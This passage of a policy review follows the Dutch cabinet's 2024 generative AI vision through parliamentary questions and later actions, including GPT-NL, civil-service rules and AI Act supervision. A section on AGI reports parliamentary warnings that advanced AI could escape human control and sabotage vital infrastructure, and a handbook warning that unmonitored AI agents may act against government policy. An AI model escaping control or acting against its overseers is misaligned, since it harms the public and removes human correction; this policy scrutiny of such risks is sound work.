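NSC, a new centrist party, doubted that higher productivity would bring more leisure and better health, and said this was true only on paper. Its members wrote that productivity growth does not by itself spread wealth fairly or give employees more free time. Van Huffelen conceded the point about wealth, and wrote that unions and employers negotiate over part of the gains and that the state redistributes through taxes and benefits. On leisure, she cited a study by the CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, which found a long trend towards a shorter working week. But she added that the cabinet wanted people to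 work more hours where possible, given the tight labour market and the ageing population.

NSC had also asked which measures would turn productivity into broad prosperity. She named no new measures and referred to advice the cabinet had requested from the Social and Economic Council. GroenLinks-PvdA had asked more bluntly whether the cabinet could guarantee that workers would benefit from the extra profits, and what safeguards a fair distribution would need. Those questions are in the February submission but not in the published exchange, where the numbering jumps from 15 to 17.

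### Copyright and creative work

Four parties asked about the use of protected work in training generative AI. Dutch law has an exception for text and data mining, in which software searches large amounts of material for patterns. Anyone may copy a work for this purpose if they have lawful access to it and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the right to do so, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Van Huffelen told GroenLinks-PvdA that the exception probably covers the training of generative AI, and that scraping is therefore not unlawful in itself. But she told D66 that nobody could yet be fully certain, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the directive behind the exception.

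The SP called the practice unlawful, unjust and undesirable and asked whether she agreed. She replied only that she had read the interview with Russell, but she responded at length to the Kunstenbond's paper. Artists can reserve the rights to their work, she wrote, but a reservation applies only to the future, and developers cannot make a model unlearn work it has already been trained on. The union also wanted a levy on AI companies, which she considered a matter for the EU.

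When the SP asked whether artists had enough protection, Van Huffelen pointed to unemployment benefit and social assistance. These protect artists from poverty after they have lost work, and only employees can claim unemployment benefit.

BBB asked whether scraping threatened independent, high-quality news. Van Huffelen again explained the exception and said publishers should organise themselves to enforce their rights. She said the AI Act would help them by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training material. Her answer was fair on copyright, but it did not address the wider concern about what happens to the supply of news if readers get their information from a chatbot instead.

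### Energy, foreign models and healthcare

The VVD asked how the cabinet would deal with AI's energy use in the short term, given the shortage of capacity on the Dutch electricity grid. Van Huffelen called the concern justified and repeated the promise not to use the technology if it did great harm to people and the planet. She expected more efficient chips to help, and noted that a one percent rise in data traffic raises energy consumption by less than one percent. The comparison is not very reassuring, because AI uses energy mainly for computing, which data traffic measures poorly. She said the grid shortage was a given for the time being and that the Ministry of Economic Affairs would commission a study that year.

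NSC asked whether Dutch data centres and the grid could support a mature AI sector. She referred the party to her answers to the VVD and GroenLinks-PvdA, neither of which contains an estimate.

The VVD asked whether foreign language models could contribute to discrimination. Van Huffelen answered that any model on the European market has to comply with the AI Act, wherever its developer is based. GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether growing dependence on foreign technology companies flatly contradicted the wish for digital autonomy. She replied that if Dutch organisations stopped using foreign models, they would miss the newest technology and the innovation that others build on it, and that a weaker economy would have less autonomy in the end. She wanted to look at the risk of each dependence while strengthening European suppliers, partly through GPT-NL, which she expected the builders to develop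 in 2024. Her argument justifies using American models now, but it doesn't indicate how much dependence would be too much.

D66 was the most impatient for results and asked for a firmer stance in favour of AI in healthcare, where the cabinet had encouraged its use but left the limits to public debate. Van Huffelen agreed that AI offered opportunities there. She listed guides for hospitals and developers from 2020 to 2022, a first inventory of opportunities and risks, and plans for groups in which care workers could learn from each other. She offered the sector more support but hardly clarified the cabinet's position, keeping to a balance between control and room to experiment.

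The party also asked what research labs on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI had achieved "apart from the partnerships themselves". She named no results in her reply, but said that more than seventy organisations were taking part in the first five labs, that one lab was studying disinformation, and that AiNed was still setting up its innovation labs.

### AGI and the loss of human control

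GroenLinks-PvdA found the vision not very concrete on AGI and asked whether the cabinet was developing a strategy for it. Van Huffelen repeated the definition and wrote that the scientific consensus was that nobody had reached AGI yet, which was firmer than the wording in the vision. She wrote that opinions differed on whether and when it would come, so the government would monitor developments. If models showed signs of AGI, she added, the dangers would count as systemic risks under the AI Act, and the models' developers would have to identify and limit them.

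She did not say whether there would be a strategy. Her plan also starts late, only after the signs appear, and relies on the company that built the model to act first. In another answer she noted that the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes or only for research and innovation. A developer could lose control of a system while testing it in its own laboratory, before there is a product to regulate.

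NSC described the danger more fully than the cabinet had. Its members wrote that a general intelligence that adapts and evolves could escape human control, with consequences ranging from social disruption to a threat to human existence. They mentioned sabotage of vital infrastructure, mass surveillance and a collapse of trust in information. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about the likelihood, but said many leading experts took the threat seriously. The party asked for a risk-based international AI strategy, modelled on the government's international cyber strategy, and for measures to limit the damage in the Netherlands if prevention failed.

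Van Huffelen answered by describing diplomatic efforts. At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, several large companies had promised access to their next models for audits before deployment, and some had since given it to AI safety institutes. The government was also taking part in talks at the UN, where she had organised a consultation on AI and democracy. The audits were relevant because the vision had called for such checks, but the Netherlands was not conducting them. She did not say what the Netherlands would ask for next or address the request for a strategy.

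NSC's members also thought the cabinet favoured releasing the weights of large models, when it had called only for rules on their release. Van Huffelen did not correct them, although the policy they described would make dangerous models easier to obtain, while the cabinet's would make them harder to obtain.

Volt asked the cabinet to reflect on existential risk and address it in the vision, and received the most direct reply. Van Huffelen cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers and wrote that a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5 percent. "At least 5 percent" would have been correct, because the median answer was 5 percent. The survey question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. She wrote that there was little agreement on when the threat might arise, then acknowledged it "in the long term".

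She mainly argued that research into transparent and safe models, international agreements and the monitoring of what AI systems can do help against both present and existential harms. All three were already in the vision, so she saw no need to change the text. Her argument is partly right, since a method for finding out a model's actual goals would be useful against fraud as well as catastrophe. But the overlap ends where a government has to decide whether to let a company train or release a system at all. The cabinet's learning approach doesn't help with that decision, because nobody can learn from an extinction. If the cabinet took even 5 percent seriously, extinction was by far the largest risk on its list, and the reply contains no measure in proportion to it.

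By the time she answered, NSC had also raised the matter in a broad committee debate on digital affairs on 22 April. The list of votes (Tweede Kamer, 2024) also includes motions on affordable internet and age checks for online services. Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), members for NSC, the ChristenUnie and the VVD, warned in their motion that people might lose control of advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government to identify how AI could threaten society and the democratic rule of law, and which measures would make the country more resilient. They also asked for an international AI strategy to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

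On 14 May an amended version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, 2024), replaced the motion. It kept the warning about control and the request to map the threats. In June Van Huffelen wrote that the government was working on the motion, but she described only the mapping and the resilience measures and again left out the strategy.

Four parties also asked about the AI advisory body, or Rapid Response Team, which the cabinet had promised to explore. Volt asked what it would mean for such a team to intervene when a development became too dangerous. Van Huffelen replied that an advisory body has no power to intervene. NSC asked why the plan was still at the exploratory stage, and she referred the party to her answers to the VVD, which give no reason. In September 2025, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra were still asking the government to set up an independent AI council (*Motie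 van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, 2025).

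## What became of the promised actions (mid-2024 to December 2026)

Three cabinets were responsible for the January 2024 actions in just over two years. Van Huffelen's cabinet left office on 2 July 2024, five days after she answered parliament's questions. A coalition of the PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB replaced it under prime minister Dick Schoof, and Zsolt Szabó became state secretary for digitalisation. The PVV left the coalition in June 2025, and the remaining ministers stayed on as caretakers. After an election in October, Rob Jetten of D66 formed a minority cabinet with the Christian Democrats and the VVD, and it took office in February 2026.

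### The progress report

The House received the promised progress report on time, as part of a collective letter from the government dated 18 December 2024. The report takes up less than three pages of the letter, which also covers topics such as culturally sensitive public services and cryptography.

Szabó reported on each of the six action lines. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had joined ALT-EDIC, the European consortium for language technology, in January 2024. The Open State Foundation had delivered its language model, Kamerdebot, that spring. Civil servants could take a course on generative AI, and more than 200 belonged to a group that exchanged practical knowledge. Officials were preparing a funding application for three pilots, one of them a Frisian language model. Most other items were due in 2025: a monitor of generative AI in government, the Social and Economic Council's advice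 on work, a study of environmental effects, new rules for civil servants and a decision on a national AI facility.

Szabó did not name GPT-NL, the AI advisory body, the validation team or the audits of advanced models, and he did not say how many of the sixty actions were complete. According to the ministry's list of settled promises, *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met Verzamelbrief Digitalisering* (2024), the report was also supposed to consider whether new actions or policies were necessary, but Szabó did not discuss this. He announced only that he would link the plans to the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS) and other policy papers, and the ministry counted the promise as fulfilled.

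### From the vision to the Digitalisation Strategy

The NDS is a joint plan of ministries, municipalities, provinces, water authorities and public service agencies. Szabó expected to send it to parliament in April 2025, and it appeared around the middle of that year. Its priorities include AI, cloud services and data.

The Schoof cabinet kept using the vision but did not adopt it as its own. In an April 2025 letter that completed one of the vision's actions, Szabó attributed the vision to the previous cabinet. The government still cited it that August for the principle "open source, unless", but put new plans in the NDS. When two VVD members asked for the government's long-term goals for AI, Szabó referred them to the coming strategy (Erkens, Buijsse and Szabó, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025).

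This move narrowed the subject. The vision covered society as a whole, including work, disinformation and large-scale accidents. The seven priorities Szabó set for the strategy in December 2024 all concern how government serves the public, protects itself and manages its own technology and staff. Pilots and language models fit well within those priorities, but it is harder to see where such a plan would deal with a dangerous model from a foreign developer.

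The strategy outlasted the Schoof cabinet. In April 2026 the interior ministry was still testing language models under its AI priority, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026).

### New rules for civil servants

The provisional rules of December 2023 applied to central government. According to the summary in Digital Government's *Preliminary position of the cabinet on Generative AI* (2023), an organisation had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a separate assessment of the algorithm for each use of generative AI, then submit the DPIA to its chief information officer and its data protection officer.

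Van Huffelen had denied that the rules amounted to a ban, but many organisations read them as one. In his letter of 22 April 2025, published by the Government of the Netherlands, Szabó wrote that organisations had found them unclear in places and often too restrictive. With the letter he sent a replacement for all levels of government, the Ministerie van BZK's *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*. (BZK is the interior ministry.)

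| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Central government and its suppliers | All levels of government and their suppliers |
| Public chatbots without a contract | Not in principle where they risk breaking the law, unless provider and user can show compliance | Not on consumer terms, even for individual use |
| Risk analysis | Compulsory, with two prescribed assessments | Compulsory, with a method the organisation chooses |
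| General attitude | Emphasis on risks | Encouragement to use the technology |

The new rules therefore require less paperwork but are formally stricter on public chatbots. The ministry says they are stricter because officials cannot make agreements with a supplier on consumer terms. A DPIA remains compulsory where privacy law requires one for processing personal data. Officials may try out new systems in a closed test environment, provided they enter no sensitive or confidential data.

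An organisation that buys a system must agree with the supplier on data sharing, how long the supplier keeps the data, and whether the supplier may retrain its model on what officials type. The ministry also recommends applications developed and managed in Europe, and prefers open models. Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025) gives two examples of acceptable use: an internal assistant that the province of South Holland built as a safer alternative to ChatGPT, and a chatbot in the municipality of Goes that answers residents' questions from a fixed set of sources.

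The handbook that came with the position is not binding. A draft from February 2025, *Overheidsbrede handreiking voor de verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI* (2025), suggests low-impact uses such as brainstorming, finding documents and simplifying texts. It also encourages organisations to write their own versions, with stricter rules if necessary. The draft goes further than the vision's advice to public bodies on one point. It warns that AI agents, which pursue goals without constant human involvement, may take decisions that conflict with government policy or ethics if nobody monitors them properly, and that the problem grows with the number of agents. The sentence that should tell organisations what to do about this is incomplete, but elsewhere the draft advises them always to build in some form of human intervention.

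Each organisation has to enforce the rules itself. On 29 August 2025, the state secretary answered more than eighty questions about them from the House's digital affairs committee in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025). Asked what happens to an official who uses a tool on consumer terms anyway, the state secretary named no penalty but said that organisations can ask their IT suppliers to block websites. Officials could not reach the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from central government devices because of an existing ban on apps from countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands.

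Microsoft 365 Copilot complied in principle with the position if used under a contract, although it uses neither open-source nor European models. But the government office that negotiates with large software suppliers had found four high risks in a data protection impact assessment and advised central government not to use Copilot yet. Microsoft had offered additional safeguards, which the office still had to assess.

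### How much government uses generative AI

In August 2025 the state secretary could not say how much each organisation or department used generative AI. Unapproved use by individual officials was hard to trace. The handbook had described use within government as frequent, citing the Court of Audit's October 2024 study of AI in central government.

The monitor that the vision had announced, carried out by the research organisation TNO, provided a more detailed count. It appeared on 3 December 2025, about half a year later than Szabó had told the House it would. For *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI*, Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues (2025) searched public sources and the national algorithm register and sent out a survey between February and June 2025. They found 81 applications, of which 37 were in daily use and 29 were experiments. Municipalities had 34, while ministries and similar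 central bodies had only five. Of the 81 applications, 63 were intended for staff and 14 for members of the public. Many were internal chatbots for general office work, such as the defence ministry's DefGPT.

Government use of generative AI has very probably grown, but the counts of 8 applications in 2024 and 81 in 2025 do not show whether it grew tenfold. Digital Government's *Government-wide Monitor on Generative AI* (2025) presented them as one year's growth. The 8 comes from a 2024 scan of all kinds of AI, which found 266 applications, whereas in 2025 the researchers searched specifically for generative AI. They also wrote that they could not establish how representative their list was. In TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* (2026), Hoekstra and Bruijne reported that organisations had become much more open about their use, so some of the "new"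 applications may have existed in 2024 without outsiders knowing.

The monitor leaves out individual use by civil servants, so it cannot show whether the rules on public chatbots work. In TNO's interviews, organisations said that staff were keen to use free tools such as ChatGPT, and many were trying to provide a safe alternative for that reason.

The researchers found no application that an organisation had stopped. Public bodies have little reason to publicise a failed pilot, so this may not mean that every pilot succeeded. Failures would have been among the most useful results for a cabinet that had promised to learn by experimenting. In April 2025 Szabó told the two VVD members that most experiments were recent and that nobody had yet evaluated their effect.

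### GPT-NL

In June 2024 Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that she still expected GPT-NL to be developed that year, with the first applications from 2025. Training began only in June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025).

By then NDP Nieuwsmedia, the publishers' association that had criticised the vision for neglecting news, had agreed to supply GPT-NL's builders with 25 years of articles from its members' newspapers. Its chair, Rien van Beemen, called the agreement a precedent for AI that does not use journalists' work without permission. Van Huffelen had advised publishers to enforce their rights, and GPT-NL also pays them and other data owners. The project uses material that is not under copyright as well.

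A presentation from the project, GPT-NL (2026), gives the scale of the training. The builders used 88 H100 chips and went through about 540 billion tokens, or pieces of words, three times. Each pass took about a month and a half:

88 chips × 4.5 months × 730 hours a month ≈ 290,000 chip-hours.

If each chip performed about 400 trillion operations a second, which is reasonable for this kind of work, training GPT-NL took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations. Common estimates for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, are around 3 × 10²³. GPT-NL was therefore trained with about as much computation as a model nearly six years older, although better methods let developers get more out of the same amount. The team also had only about 10,000 examples for teaching the model to follow instructions, and was aiming for 15,000. These figures support the cabinet's 2024 warning that catching up would be hard because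 success depends on scale.

GPT-NL, promised for 2024, reached its first users more than a year late. CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) announced the model's arrival in February 2026, but it was ready only for testing. Five organisations began feasibility studies with a beta version late that month, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. The plan was to have ten by spring and a wider commercial roll-out in the second half of the year. The national library started its own study of possible uses in June, and CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) still described the model as under development.

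The €13.5 million paid for only the start of the work on GPT-NL. In an interview published by TNO (2026), a member of the team said that many people had realised only later that a first version does not finish the job, and that the work needs a lot of capital and a long commitment. She did not think GPT-NL had to match the world's best models, as long as it was useful in practice.

That is a sensible aim for a small public project, but it doesn't remove the larger dependence on foreign AI. In August 2025 the state secretary wrote that the Netherlands was falling further behind in developing the most powerful AI, and that requiring public bodies to use only Dutch or European applications would be unworkable. In June 2026 TNO Vector reported that many government applications still relied on American models.

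### European cooperation and the AI facility

The vision proposed exploring membership of ALT-EDIC, a consortium that is setting up shared European infrastructure for language technology. The Netherlands joined in the month the vision appeared. AiNed, the national AI investment programme, represents the country in the consortium with support from TNO. Van Huffelen hoped the consortium would allow the country to build on GPT-NL.

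The proposal for a public test facility grew into a plan for a Dutch AI factory, a centre with a supercomputer and expert support for people who build AI. During 2024 three ministries worked out three options: use existing resources, invest more in Europe's AI factories, or start one in the Netherlands. By August 2025 a formal bid to start one in Groningen had gone to EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, which selected it that October. Companies, researchers and public bodies are to develop models there and test them before they reach the market. The state secretary wrote that the government would favour applications based on those models as far as possible when it buys or uses AI.

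### Work, energy and training data

The Social and Economic Council delivered its advice on AI and work in May 2025, slightly later than planned. The advice had little visible effect on the government's answers that August. Asked whether AI would help shrink the civil service, the state secretary referred to the advice but repeated Van Huffelen's argument about new tasks and rising prosperity almost word for word. The state secretary added that AI was not a general solution to the cuts, because its effects differ greatly by task and it can even hinder work that requires judgement.

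The interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University to study the energy use, water use and emissions of generative AI in government. But in August 2025 the state secretary decided not to limit the emissions of AI models, to leave organisations room to experiment. Central government requires its data centres to use renewable energy and to send at least half of their electricity to the computing equipment. The second requirement is lenient, because a centre could meet it while using as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing. It also doesn't limit total electricity use, so the vision's promise not to use AI that does great harm still lacked a definition of such harm.

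The government had promised to set conditions on the origin of training data, but it issued a recommendation instead. The state secretary advised organisations to include a contract clause in which the supplier declares that its training data do not infringe copyright, but declined to require that suppliers had paid the creators. The ministry had asked a government centre for information security and privacy to work out purchasing conditions. "Open source, unless" was also a recommendation, with no target.

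### Supervisors for the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In November the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure led a group of regulators that advised the cabinet on how to divide supervision. The Ministry of Economic Affairs also started a trial of the regulatory sandbox.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their supervisors. On 29 August the Dutch cabinet was still preparing the arrangements and promised to give the House more information that autumn. It had already designated the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, including the Data Protection Authority, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and several judicial authorities.

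The delay mattered little for large generative models, because the European AI Office supervises their developers. It mattered more for the applications that companies and public bodies build on these models. For example, a national supervisor would be mainly responsible for checking an application that an employer used to select job candidates.

### Audits, the validation team and the advisory body

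Van Huffelen wrote in June 2024 that the government had argued at the OECD and the UN for rules on the safety and interpretability of generative models. This fulfilled the vision's promise to speak up. Any effect abroad is difficult to judge because she named no proposal and no country that had adopted one.

The closest equivalent to the audits that the cabinet had wanted came from European law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by trying to get round their own safeguards. In some cases the AI Office can take a model off the market, a power that the Netherlands could not have had alone. But developers carry out the evaluations themselves and do not need the AI Office's approval before release. Withdrawing a model also would not help once its weights are public, so the rules on release that the cabinet had wanted still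 matter.

Van Huffelen told GroenLinks-PvdA that the Government AI Validation Team had no direct power to make developers disclose anything, so a foreign developer could refuse to let the team examine a new model.

The AI advisory body was still being planned in June 2024. Officials from three ministries had held many talks about it, and the main idea from these talks was a council that would look at new developments and the opportunities or threats they bring, in constant dialogue with the government. The officials were examining whether the Dutch framework law on advisory bodies offered a legal basis. The exploration was due to end in 2024, well before Kathmann and Six Dijkstra requested an independent council.
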